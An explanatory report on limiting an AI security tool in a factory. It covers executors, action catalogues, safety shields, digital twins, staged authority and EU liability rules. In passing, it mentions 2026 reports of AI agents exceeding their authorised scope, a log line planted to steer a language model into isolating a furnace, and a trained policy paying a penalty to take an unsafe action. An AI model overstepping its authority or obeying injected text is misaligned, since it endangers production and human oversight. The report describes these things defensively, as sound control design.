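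### Deciding to restart

Stopping an attack doesn't make a plant ready to produce. In SANS's 2025 survey, almost 20 percent of affected facilities needed more than a month to recover fully. SANS also warns that an incident can look contained on the computers while set points in the process are still changing unexpectedly.

A plant has to decide whether to reconnect the network, whether to run the equipment and whether to ship the products. Each decision needs different knowledge, so it makes sense to name a different person to make each one.

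| Decision | Who decides | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect the furnace PLC | Shift supervisor, with the security analyst's agreement | Evidence that the intruder has lost access, and someone at the furnace |
| Run the next batch | Shift supervisor | The process engineer's approval of the PLC program and recipe |
| Ship the steel | Quality manager | Reliable records or new tests of the parts |

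The shift supervisor should be able to refuse a restart even if the production manager wants one. The quality manager needs the same independence, because a full warehouse and an impatient customer create strong pressure to ship.

To verify the PLC's program, an engineer connects a clean laptop directly to the PLC, copies the program and compares it with an approved version stored offline. She also has to compare the set points, timer values and network settings, since an attacker can do damage without changing the program. If she finds a difference that nobody can explain, she reloads the approved version. A thoroughly compromised PLC might return a clean copy while running something else, so in a serious case the plant should also reinstall the PLC's operating software or replace the device.

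The approved version must be free of the intruder's changes. According to Briggs, the attackers at Norsk Hydro got in through an infected email about three months before they encrypted anything. A plant in that position might reload an altered program if it restored last month's backup. Engineers should therefore keep several older copies and a signed record of every authorised change, so that they can tell a repair from sabotage.

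Next, staff heat the furnace empty and compare the temperature on the screen with the reading on the separately wired thermometer. They then check that the door stays shut when the rack is full and that the over-temperature cut-out works. The supervisor should load a batch of steel only after these tests.

The plant may also lack reliable temperature records for the steel it made on the night of the incident. If the tool isolated the HMI server at 03:00 and the historian got its readings from that server, the plant has no temperature record for the second half of the batch. If an intruder controlled the server before then, the record for the first half may be false. Eurasia Review points out that restoring a server doesn't prove that products made while its records were unreliable meet their specifications. It recommends independent measurements and protected production records. It also advises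 buyers and suppliers to agree in advance which lots to quarantine, who may release them and how to notify the receiving plant.

The hypothetical plant could record the separately wired thermometer's readings on a device that isn't connected to the network. If that record shows a normal cycle, the quality manager may need only a few hardness tests to release the batch. Without the record, she has to rely on tests alone, but testing a few well-chosen parts may still be enough because a wrong furnace temperature tends to affect the whole batch.

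Tampering with the robot cell is harder to find because it might spoil only some of the parts. If a share *d* of them is defective, the chance that at least one appears in a random sample of *n* parts is approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If one part in ten is defective, the plant has to test 29 parts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defect. If one in a hundred is defective, it has to test 299. When a single defect could injure someone, the plant has to test every part or scrap the lot.

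## Technical limits on what a tool may execute

Supervisors miss calls, and tired ones approve requests they should refuse. A plant therefore also needs technical limits on its AI security tool that apply even when nobody is paying attention. The most important limit prevents the tool from carrying out its own decisions.

### Separating proposals from execution

In the invented plant, the tool has no password for the firewall, the vendor gateway or the network switches. It sends its proposals to a small separate program, the executor, which holds those passwords. The executor accepts only actions from a fixed list. It checks each proposal against the plant's rules and then carries it out or refuses it.

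An outsider might still get a language model to propose isolating the furnace by writing in a log file that company policy requires it. But the executor doesn't read log files, and it applies the same checks whatever led to the proposal.

Reports published in 2026 describe AI agents that went beyond the scope their operators had authorised. These reports are poor evidence of how often a factory's security tool would do so, but they are a good reason not to rely on instructions alone. If the plant only tells an agent never to touch the furnace, compliance depends on the agent's model. An agent without the firewall password can't change the firewall unless it finds the password or breaks into the executor. The executor should therefore run on its own computer, and the tool should not have permission to change the executor's rules.

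*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a separation, built for an educational network. Only one component can change the firewall. It compares the target with a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives and again just before acting, in case someone has added an address in between. The invented plant needs the second check too, because a supervisor might approve isolating an empty furnace at 06:00 and a colleague might load a batch at 06:05.

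### What a well-defined action contains

The executor's list has to be precise. Ghanem gives "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" as a well-defined action. "Block suspicious traffic" is not one, because it leaves open which protocol and devices it affects, for how long and with whose approval. He recommends a catalogue that describes every action before the plant deploys the tool. An entry in the invented plant's catalogue might look like this:

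| Field | Isolate the engineering workstation |
|---|---|
| Target | The workstation's port on the network switch, and nothing else |
| Benefit | Stops program changes and malware coming from the workstation |
| Conditions | Suspicious activity continues after the vendor's session has ended, and no program is loading onto a PLC |
| Side effects | Engineers can't repair or diagnose PLC programs over the network |
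| Required approval | None, unless the shift supervisor vetoes the action within five minutes |
| Maximum duration | Until 08:00, when an engineer must renew or end it |
| If nobody responds at 08:00 | The workstation stays isolated and the executor calls the process engineer |
| Rollback | Reopen the port and check that the workstation can reach each PLC |
| Record | The alarm, the checks, any veto, the result and the time of each |

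The side effects are the hardest part of a catalogue entry to fill in. A security engineer can read the target from a network diagram, but only someone who knows the PLC programs can say which machines will stop. If nobody can complete that field, the action shouldn't be in the catalogue.

The record should list approval and result separately, as Huynh and colleagues do, because an approved firewall change can still fail. A supervisor who sees only "approved" may believe the intruder has lost access.

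### The safety shield

Before the executor acts, a safety shield checks the proposal. This is a simple check, separate from the AI, that blocks any proposed action violating a fixed plant constraint. Ghanem writes the rule as

*a*_exec = π(*b*) if Σ(π(*b*), *b*) = 1, otherwise *a*_safe

As before, *b* is the tool's belief and π(*b*) is the action its policy proposes. The shield Σ returns 1 if the proposed action passes every constraint. If the action fails any of them, the executor instead carries out *a*_safe, a fallback chosen in advance, such as keeping the current settings or only increasing passive monitoring.

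Ghanem's constraints forbid active scanning of fragile PLCs, unauthorised changes to safety systems and any action that delays control traffic beyond its limit. The tool may not change the network's segmentation during an emergency unless the plant has pre-approved the change, nor may it restrict write commands during a safety-critical recovery, when operators need those commands most.

The idea comes from general machine learning research. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of shield. One gives the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other lets it choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Both must account for the later effects of an action. In one of the paper's examples, a water tank must never run dry, and its inflow switch must stay in position for three time steps after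 each change. The shield must therefore prevent the program from closing the inflow if the water left in the tank could drain out within three steps.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box, so a plant could put the same shield around a vendor's tool even if it can't inspect how the tool works.

Suppose the invented plant's engineers write these constraints:

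- No action may interrupt a connection to the furnace PLC unless the furnace is cold and empty.
- If the furnace PLC and the separately wired thermometer disagree, the shield treats the furnace as in use.
- Every running cell must keep at least one working operator screen.
- Nothing may isolate the workstation while a program is loading onto a PLC.

At 03:00, the vendor's program is on the furnace PLC, the session has ended and the workstation has connected to the PLC again.

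| Time | Proposed action | What the shield finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | Isolate the furnace PLC | Both instruments read 850 degrees, so the furnace is in use | Refused. The executor records the PLC's traffic and asks the supervisor |
| 03:00 | Isolate the workstation | No program is loading, and every cell keeps its screen | Passed. The five-minute veto period begins |
| 03:05 | Isolate the workstation | The same, on a second check | The executor closes the workstation's port |
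| Sunday | Isolate the furnace PLC | The furnace is cold and empty, and both instruments agree | The executor isolates the PLC and informs the supervisor |

The shield blocks automatic isolation of the PLC whether or not the alarm is real. Its main strength is that this protects the batch from all ten of the plant's daily false alarms without having to recognise any of them. The disadvantage is that staff have to isolate the PLC by hand when an attack is real.

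### Why a penalty during training isn't enough

The reward in Ghanem's system already includes a heavy penalty for unsafe actions, so a shield may seem unnecessary. But a penalty only sets a price, and a policy will pay it if the expected benefit is high enough. Suppose the designers of the invented plant's tool set a penalty of 500,000 euros for isolating the furnace during a batch, on top of the 60,000 euros for the interrupted cycle. If isolation prevents 2 million euros of damage in a real attack, the policy gains by isolating the PLC when

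*p* × 2,000,000 > 560,000

The tool is trained to isolate the furnace whenever it puts the probability of an attack above 28 percent, so if it mistakes an urgent repair for an attack and puts the probability at 40 percent, it will isolate the furnace.

A penalty of 5 million euros would make isolation a bad choice even if an attack were certain. But the policy learns from simulated examples and can still misjudge situations that were rare in them. Penalties can also make a policy overly conservative because, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, they often need large or problem-specific values. A tool trained this way might be slow to end even a vendor's session. According to *FAITH* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that safety and performance compete within the same training objective, so improving one can hold back the other.

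*Learning When to Act* (2026) compared a penalty with a hard override on simulated control tasks. With the penalty, the policy broke the safety limit up to 35.4 percent of the time on a simulated quadrotor. With the override, by design, it never did. These were not industrial systems, but factories have at least as much reason to want a hard limit. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) observes that process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, both during and after training. Standard methods for training under constraints mainly keep the limits on average, after training.

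Ghanem uses both a penalty and a shield. The penalty trains the policy to propose fewer forbidden actions, and the shield blocks any it still proposes. Using both is sensible because each blocked proposal wastes time during an attack.

### Ghanem's simulated factory

Ghanem's study is the fullest test so far of a learned policy behind such limits in a factory setting. The partially observable decision process behind the tool's belief and policy has seven parts:

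*M* = (*S*, *A*, *O*, *T*, *Z*, *R*, γ)

*S* is the set of hidden states, for example whether an intruder controls the engineering workstation. *A* is the set of actions, such as demanding a second proof of identity at the gateway, and *O* is the set of observations, such as an alert about a login at night. *T* gives the probability of each next state after an action, and *Z* gives the probability of each observation in a given state. *R* is the reward, and γ, a number from 0 to just under 1, determines how much future rewards count.

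A small example with invented figures shows how the belief changes. Suppose the tool starts with a 1 percent probability that the workstation is compromised. An odd login occurs in 50 percent of cases if it is compromised and in 5 percent if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after one odd login is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9 percent

A second sign that is equally informative and independent of the first raises the probability of an attack to about 50 percent. So the tool can tighten vendor logins after the first sign and wait for the second before proposing stronger measures. But 50 percent is far too high if both signs have the same harmless cause.

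The simulated manufacturer has 120 employees, and its 74 networked assets include 12 PLCs, an engineering workstation, two remote-access gateways and 18 sensing or edge devices. The attacker sends an engineer a deceptive maintenance message, steals a password, opens a remote session, moves through the network and tries to write to a PLC without authority. Ghanem compared four strategies over 1,000 simulated attacks:

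| Strategy | Attacks that reached the process | Mean time to detection | Mean time to containment | False positives a day | Burden (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static defence | 24.7% | 196 min | 310 min | 9 | 22 |
| Static, with extra monitoring at the gateway and workstation | 13.1% | 134 min | 220 min | 13 | 31 |
| Threshold rules | 7.1% | 86 min | 145 min | 22 | 44 |
| Learned policy | 3.3% | 51 min | 90 min | 11 | 36 |

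The extra monitoring alone nearly halved the share of successful attacks, without any adaptive software. A plant that can't yet support a learned policy could start with this monitoring. The learned policy did better than the threshold rules on every measure, but it created more work than either static defence.

Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. If each strategy faced 1,000 attacks, random variation would move the 3.3 percent figure by only about one percentage point either way. The main uncertainty is whether a real plant and its attackers resemble the simulation, and more runs cannot settle that. Ghanem lists attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem.

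The study also can't show how well the shield works, because all four strategies obeyed the same hard constraints. Measuring the shield's effect would require a comparison with and without it. The burden score combines analysts' workload, storage, computing and network delay but leaves out lost production. A false positive in the study is a harmless event sent to an analyst, so the figure of 11 a day doesn't measure how often the tool would interrupt a machine by mistake. Ghanem recommends counting violations of safety constraints but doesn't report a count.

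Even the learned policy took 90 simulated minutes on average to contain an attack. An AI model in the Booz Allen tests reached the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Ghanem measures containment time from the attacker's first action, but his results don't show that the policy could stop such a fast attack.

### Fixed rules with a local language model

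Huynh and colleagues give the AI much less authority than Ghanem does. In their design, fixed rules set an alert's severity and the response to it before the language model receives the alert. If the plant's policy permits, the system contains a high-risk event immediately. A medium-risk event waits for an administrator's approval, and a low-risk one goes on a watch list. The language model is small, runs on the organisation's own computer, and only explains the alert and suggests how to investigate it. Another program checks the model's answer and replaces anything the evidence doesn't support.

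The rules produced the expected severity and response in all 30 tests at or near their thresholds. The researchers then ran ten artificial cases three times each, with and without the model. Rules and stored reference texts alone met every criterion in all 30 runs. With the model, only 18 of 30 runs did, even though the checking program intervened in every run, and the analysis took about 38 seconds longer on average. When eight alerts arrived together, one was queued for nearly two minutes before the model processed it.

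These tests favoured the rules because the criteria measured how closely responses matched predefined answers. A larger model might also do better. The study covers an educational network, starts after another system has raised the alert, and includes no trial with working administrators. It is still good evidence that a plant gains little by using a small language model to handle a familiar alert with a known response. Huynh and colleagues suggest saving the model for unfamiliar alerts and fragmented evidence.

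This is consistent with Ghanem's finding that a learned policy did better than threshold rules. His policy had to recognise an attack from weak signs spread over hours, while the rules in the other study handled alerts that already had a category. A factory could use a learned policy to notice attacks and propose responses, and fixed rules to decide which responses may run.

If the rules-based system crashes while changing the firewall, it doesn't repeat the action when it restarts. It compares its records with the actual firewall rules and, if it can't establish what happened, waits for a person. A factory should copy this precaution. Without it, a restarted executor in the invented plant might isolate the HMI server again just after the supervisor had reconnected it.

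### Trials on a digital twin

A plant can also try an action on a digital twin before trying it on the real network or process. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes testing a language model's commands on an emulated copy of the affected system before deploying them. The network in the paper has five servers and no machinery, so this kind of twin can show that a command fails or disables the wrong service, but not that it has a physical effect, such as letting a furnace cool.

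That requires a digital twin that includes the physical process. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a defence that keeps changing network addresses so that an intruder's map of the plant goes out of date. Before each change, a neural network trained on data from a water-treatment testbed predicts the process over the next ten seconds. One tank's level must stay between 500 and 800 millimetres. The shield permits a change only if the predicted level stays between about 541 and 759 millimetres, which leaves a margin of 30 millimetres at each end plus about 11 more for forecasting errors.

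In 50 simulated half-hour runs, the process never left its limits. Without the shield it did so eight times. This isn't a clean comparison between a shield and a penalty, because removing the shield also removed the penalty for unsafe proposals. Fifty runs are also too few to show that violations are rare. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8 percent per run

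At that rate, a plant running around the clock would have almost three violations a day.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the digital twin with a much simpler check, which would allow a change whenever the process is currently near its set point. The simple check might do nearly as well, so a plant should try it before paying for a twin.

A twin also goes out of date as equipment wears. When the researchers gave theirs an error equivalent to a 10 percent loss of pump efficiency, there was one violation in 50 runs, and there were five when they combined several kinds of wear. The invented plant's twin could be wrong from the start. If its builders didn't know that the furnace PLC switches off the heaters after ten seconds without contact, the twin would predict that isolation is harmless.

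### Staged deployment

Since neither a simulation nor a twin can reproduce the whole plant, the tool should gain authority gradually. Ghanem proposes five stages. First, the plant records its assets, connections and safety constraints. Second, it identifies which controls may safely change. Third, it trains the policy away from live equipment, with the shield already active. Fourth, the tool runs in advisory mode while the plant records which recommendations operators accept. Fifth, the plant automates only passive, reversible actions such as extra logging. More disruptive actions still need approval, unless the plant has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

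Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that their system spend two weeks observing, then two weeks operating with wider safety margins. It may go into full operation only after 5,000 address changes without a violation. This threshold can work because the system changes addresses every few minutes.

Serious containment is much rarer. With two independent detectors, the invented plant would get about seven proposals a year to isolate the furnace, so a two-week trial would probably include none. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one proposal in 20 is wrong, the plant would need about 59 correct proposals in a row, which would take more than eight years. Within weeks, the plant can gather enough evidence to give the tool authority over vendor sessions, because the tool raises about ten alarms a day. For the furnace, the plant has to rely on drills and recorded incidents, and it may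 reasonably decide never to automate isolation during a batch.

The tool should return to advisory mode after a major update, because its track record is from the old version. It should also return to advisory mode when engineers change a PLC program that the side effects listed in the catalogue depend on.

### One-way links and hardwired safety circuits

Every limit described so far depends on software, which can have faults that an intruder may exploit. A one-way link, often called a data diode, sets a physical limit. It usually has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no message can travel back. If the invented plant sent copies of the furnace zone's traffic to the tool through such a link, the tool could monitor the zone but could not send anything back through the link, even if an intruder controlled the tool.

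The drawback is that the tool can't contain an intrusion through the one-way link either. This suits the furnace during a batch, when the tool may only recommend isolation. If the plant also wants the tool to isolate the PLC when the furnace is cold, it needs a second path through the executor, which the one-way link doesn't protect. The link also doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the furnace through the engineering workstation.

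A physical control can be built to allow only one action. For example, the plant could give the executor a relay that can only disconnect the vendor gateway's cable. Someone who took control of the relay could lock vendors out, at a cost of 200 euros each time, but couldn't use it to change a firewall rule or stop a PLC.

The emergency stops and the over-temperature cut-out need the strongest separation because they have to work when everything else has failed. Their separate wiring provides most of that separation, but plants should also look for indirect connections. The tool can still affect a separately wired cut-out if the cut-out's power comes from a socket that can be switched off over the network.

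### How the limits can fail

Engineers will probably forget some constraints. The invented plant's shield protects connections to the furnace PLC, but the furnace door also depends on the robot PLC. If the tool stopped the robot PLC, the "rack empty" signal would never be sent, even though every connection to the furnace still worked. A catalogue reduces this danger because the executor rejects any action the plant hasn't listed, so a forgotten constraint matters only for the few listed actions.

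Actions that are harmless separately can also do damage together. Isolating the main HMI server may be acceptable while the backup is running, and so may restarting the backup while the main server is running. Doing both at once leaves the operators without screens. The plant's constraint therefore requires a working screen in each cell instead of naming a server the tool may not touch. The shield should also limit how often the tool may repeat an action, since short isolations add up.

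An attacker can falsify the plant state that the shield relies on. In Ghanem's formula, the shield receives the same belief *b* as the policy, so false data could mislead both. Digital signatures on sensor data don't solve this because a compromised sensor can correctly sign a false reading, as Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*.

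An independent physical check helps more. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues compare the change in a tank's level with the water flowing in and out. With this check and a related test, attackers who had corrupted the twin's training data got an unsafe action approved in 12.1 percent of trials, down from 78.5 percent. The check doesn't catch an attacker who alters both the sensor readings and the command records so that the sums still balance. The invented plant's separately wired thermometer is also an independent check, although it can't show whether a cold furnace is empty.

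Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If a shield refuses containment during a real attack, the intruder keeps working, whereas the plant loses only one chance to confuse an intruder when the address-changing system refuses a change. If the intruder has lowered the furnace's set point, a fallback that keeps the current settings ruins the batch within minutes. A better fallback would block writes from the engineering workstation, leave the operators' screens and the robot's signal alone, and call the supervisor. The plant has to choose a fallback for each action and production state, and test it as carefully as the action it replaces.

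Sometimes no listed action is safe. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues prevent this by never letting the system enter a state with no safe way out, provided that the shields' model of the surroundings is correct. An attacker may still push the process into such a state, and Abbas and colleagues generated attacks that did so. The shield can then only pass the decision to a person or a safety system.

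Rollback restores only the network, and it can take longer than the software indicates. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues cite measurements in which some commercial switches confirmed a new rule before it took effect. The delay reached 400 milliseconds on one switch and, in rare cases, 22 seconds on another. The conveyor in the invented plant stops after about 1.5 seconds without messages. The executor should therefore check that messages are getting through again before reporting the connection restored.

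No rollback can restore a ruined batch, so each catalogue entry should also give the deadline for undoing the action in time to save the product. If the furnace PLC loses its connections at 03:00 but keeps heating, the deadline is just before 05:30. If the PLC switches off the heaters after ten seconds, the deadline is ten seconds after 03:00, which leaves no time for anyone to notice a mistake. In the second case, the shield should treat the isolation as irreversible, even if the executor can easily delete the firewall rule.

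## Responsibility under standards and law

When an AI security tool ruins a batch that rollback cannot restore, who should bear the loss depends on what each party had a duty to do. No single rulebook for AI containment in factories defines those duties, so a plant has to combine government guidance, most of it voluntary, with European laws written mainly for other purposes.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

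CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued its guidance on AI in OT with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure who use machine learning, language models or AI agents in OT. It is voluntary and does not create or override legal duties. Several security vendors contributed, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks.

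The agencies hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use. They add that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. Some of their advice bears directly on containment:

- Plants should limit AI's active control of OT infrastructure without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays.
- Any process that uses AI needs a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual operation.
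- Plants should decide in advance how poor an AI system's results may become before they switch back to a system without AI.

"Limit" is weaker than "forbid", and the agencies don't define active control. Ending a vendor's session in the invented plant changes nothing on any machine, so the plant could reasonably treat it as outside the advice. Isolating the furnace PLC is harder to classify, because it sends no command to the heaters but can ruin the batch. The NSA (2025), one of the agencies, summarises the advice as putting a human in the loop for critical decisions. Under this wording, the deciding factor is an action's consequences, so a person should decide whether to isolate the furnace PLC.

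It is also unclear whether a pre-approved action satisfies the advice. People choose the action and its conditions in advance, but "in the loop" usually means that a person approves each case. A cautious plant operator would use pre-approval only where a mistake would do little harm.

The guidance mentions "autonomous defense" for OT and IT in a table of AI applications by Purdue level, where the phrase describes what IT systems at levels 4 and 5 may do. The adjacent list of AI uses covers threat detection and decision support, but not containment. The guidance therefore neither officially approves nor bans isolating PLCs automatically.

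CISA and its partners prefer that plants push data out of the OT network to the AI system, without giving the system lasting access back in. A tool that only observes or recommends can work this way. Containment is harder to fit with this advice because it requires action inside the network. Having a separate executor carry out that action reduces the conflict, since the AI itself still has no access.

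### What NIST and CISA advise about containment

In *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, NIST's main publication on the subject, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) accept that responding to an incident may involve shutting down a process or disconnecting communications. They want plants to understand these effects and communicate them during the response. A tool's catalogue of permitted actions, which lists their side effects, can supply that information.

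They also warn that behaviour that elsewhere would suggest an intrusion may be normal in OT, and that OT security staff must help interpret alerts from network monitoring. This is an argument against acting on unfiltered alarms. But they also suggest designing unstaffed sites so that a remote shutdown or disconnection can limit the damage until someone arrives. A person can trigger such a shutdown from a distance, so the suggestion isn't advice to automate it. Still, the case for a pre-approved disconnection is stronger at an unstaffed pumping station than at a factory with a supervisor on site all night.

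CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with other US government departments, is more specific about containment but doesn't discuss AI tools. Zero trust assumes an intruder may already be inside the network, so it checks every request for access. CISA and its partners consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply the version used in office networks wholesale to operational technology. They warn that software which blocks activity on computers can interfere with operators' work or compromise safety-critical processes unless plants carefully restrict what it may block.

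Guidance on isolating industrial control systems assumes that people carry out the isolation. A response plan should define when and where to disconnect systems and name the staff authorised to do it. Security teams should work out with operators which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. Isolation can cause a safety incident, so partial separation may be a better first step.

Two examples in the guide show that the right response depends on the equipment. If an intruder has compromised a safety network, shutting down early may limit the harm to a financial loss. If the compromised computer is an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, the owner may choose to keep producing. The invented plant would be in the second situation after isolating its workstation, unless the intruder had already altered a PLC program.

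CISA also recommends that people who can judge the effects on engineering, safety and operations formally review changes, including changes to zero-trust policies. When a tool writes a firewall rule within seconds, there is no time for a board to review the rule first, so the plant can have the board review each catalogue entry before the tool may use it.

This advice is mostly consistent with the essential-functions rule in IEC 62443. The guidance is voluntary, but a court or insurer could use it as evidence of what a careful plant would have done.

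### Whether the EU AI Act requires human oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, disregarding or reversing its output, and stopping it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

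These duties closely resemble the conditions for real human authority, but Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A tool that acts first and reports afterwards might therefore comply, as long as a supervisor can stop it and reverse the action in time.

None of this applies unless the tool is high-risk. One way to qualify is through the critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III of the Act, which covers AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry doesn't cover ordinary factories. Even at a waterworks, a pure security tool would probably fall outside it, because recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts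 interpret an EU law but isn't binding.

The word "solely" leaves room for dispute. If a vendor advertises that its tool also stops a pump when it detects a command that could injure someone, the tool has a safety purpose too, and the exclusion probably no longer applies. The advertisement matters because sales material counts as evidence of a system's intended purpose under the Act.

AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The Act originally defined a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The second test was broad, since a tool that wrongly cuts off a furnace can endanger property.

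According to recital 7 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety. Building a system into a regulated machine doesn't by itself give it a safety function, and systems intended only for purposes such as automation or convenience don't have one.

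Two questions remain unsettled. The first is whether a vendor that promises to prevent sabotage is promising a safety function, since it is promising to reduce a risk to property. Recital 55 suggests it is not, but that recital concerns critical infrastructure, and a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning covers machines. The second is how to treat a component that is dangerous only when it fails. Recital 7 focuses on the safety function and doesn't explain this. A vendor whose product is a borderline case should get legal advice on the amended definition itself.

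The omnibus also changed which law sets the requirements for machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French occupational risk organisation, explains that machinery has moved from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, therefore no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), part of the omnibus, instructs the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Those additions will determine how much human oversight machine builders have to provide.

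The omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include those under the critical-infrastructure entry. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products as a safety component.

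One duty in the Act also covers ordinary AI systems. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it, but in recital 8 of the omnibus the European Union replaces this with a duty to take measures that support their learning. The duty extends to people who operate the system on the organisation's behalf, which would include analysts at an outside security provider. The requirement is modest, but it gives the plant a legal reason to train supervisors on the tool's false alarms.

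### What the Machinery Regulation and NIS2 add

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and mainly binds manufacturers. They must design machines so that neither connecting another device nor a reasonably foreseeable malicious attempt on the control system creates a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in software that matters for its safety. A manufacturer that follows these rules has to consider what a robot does when an attacker breaks its network connection, which should also make the robot safer when a security tool breaks it by mistake.

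A plant takes on the manufacturer's duties if it modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs new protective measures. Copying network traffic to a security tool wouldn't have that effect, but connecting the tool to the robot's protective stop might. That connection could also make the plant the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, because the plant would be giving the tool a new purpose.

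NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, regulates organisations instead of products. It covers several branches of manufacturing, including vehicles, machinery and electrical equipment. In these branches it generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees, or with turnover and a balance sheet both above 10 million euros. Covered companies must manage cyber risks proportionately, which includes handling incidents, keeping the business running and checking the security of suppliers. Their management must approve and supervise these measures and can be liable for failures. Many companies that provide security services also have duties under NIS2.

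NIS2 doesn't specify which actions a person must approve. Management has to weigh how automatic responses can help the company handle incidents against how they can endanger business continuity. Managers provide little oversight if they approve "AI-based protection" without knowing that it can isolate a furnace.

Under NIS2, a covered company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The definition of an incident includes events that make services unavailable and doesn't require an attacker. A mistaken containment could therefore be reportable if it severely disrupts operations. One lost furnace batch probably wouldn't reach that level, but a week without production probably would. Details differ between countries because national laws put NIS2 into effect.

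### The invented plant under these rules

Suppose the invented plant is in the EU and has 120 employees. Its vendor sells the tool purely as a defence against intrusions.

| Rule | Probable position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Doesn't apply, because the plant makes steel parts | The plant sells waste heat to a town's heating network, and the tool protects people or equipment there |
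| AI Act, safety component of a machine | Doesn't apply, because the tool guards the network | The robot's builder supplies the tool as a way of stopping the robot safely |
| AI Act, staff knowledge | Applies, because the plant uses an AI system | Nothing likely |
| Machinery Regulation | Binds the builders of new machines | The plant makes a major safety-related change itself |
| NIS2 | Depends on the product | Axle parts for cars would probably bring the plant under the directive, but hinges probably wouldn't |

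The AI Act therefore probably allows the plant to let the tool isolate the furnace without asking anyone. Doing so would still be a poor decision for the reasons given in the cost rule, and it would not protect the plant from liability if the isolation caused harm.

### Responsibility for a mistaken containment

Suppose at 03:00 the tool isolates the furnace PLC because of a false alarm. The PLC switches off the heaters ten seconds later, and the batch is lost. Four parties may have contributed to the loss.

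| Party | What it controls | A failure that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant owner | The tool's authority, the catalogue and staffing | It let the tool isolate the furnace after its own engineer had warned about the heaters |
| Tool vendor | The software, updates and instructions | An update changed the tool's mode from recommending to acting, and nobody told the plant |
| Machine builder | The original PLC program and its documentation | The manual didn't mention that the heaters switch off without network contact |
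| Outside security provider | Its analysts and the actions they carry out | An analyst isolated the furnace, although the contract allowed only the ending of vendor sessions |

CISA and its partners advise everyone involved to agree on roles in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They also state that humans are responsible for safety, but they don't specify which humans. If the tool carried out a pre-approved action exactly as written, responsibility rests on the decision to approve that action for the catalogue, which may have been made months earlier and without the supervisor who was on duty during the incident.

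A loss often has several causes. The builder's manual may have omitted the ten-second rule, the plant may never have tested a disconnection, and the provider's analyst may have exceeded her authority. Suppose a court attributes 50 percent of the 60,000-euro loss to the provider, 30 percent to the builder and 20 percent to the plant. The plant would recover 48,000 euros. But a low liability cap can matter more than who was at fault. If the contract caps the provider's liability at 10,000 euros, the plant recovers only 28,000 (10,000 from the provider and 18,000 from the builder) and bears the remaining 32,000.

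An injury changes the legal position. Suppose the tool wrongly stops the robot, and hot steel falls from the robot's gripper onto a technician. The plant has duties to her as her employer, and national law determines what the plant or its accident insurer pays. She may also have a claim against a manufacturer.

A new EU directive on product liability covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A contract between the plant and the vendor can't limit this claim. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the plant couldn't use it to recover the cost of the steel. It would need a good contract or a claim under national law instead.

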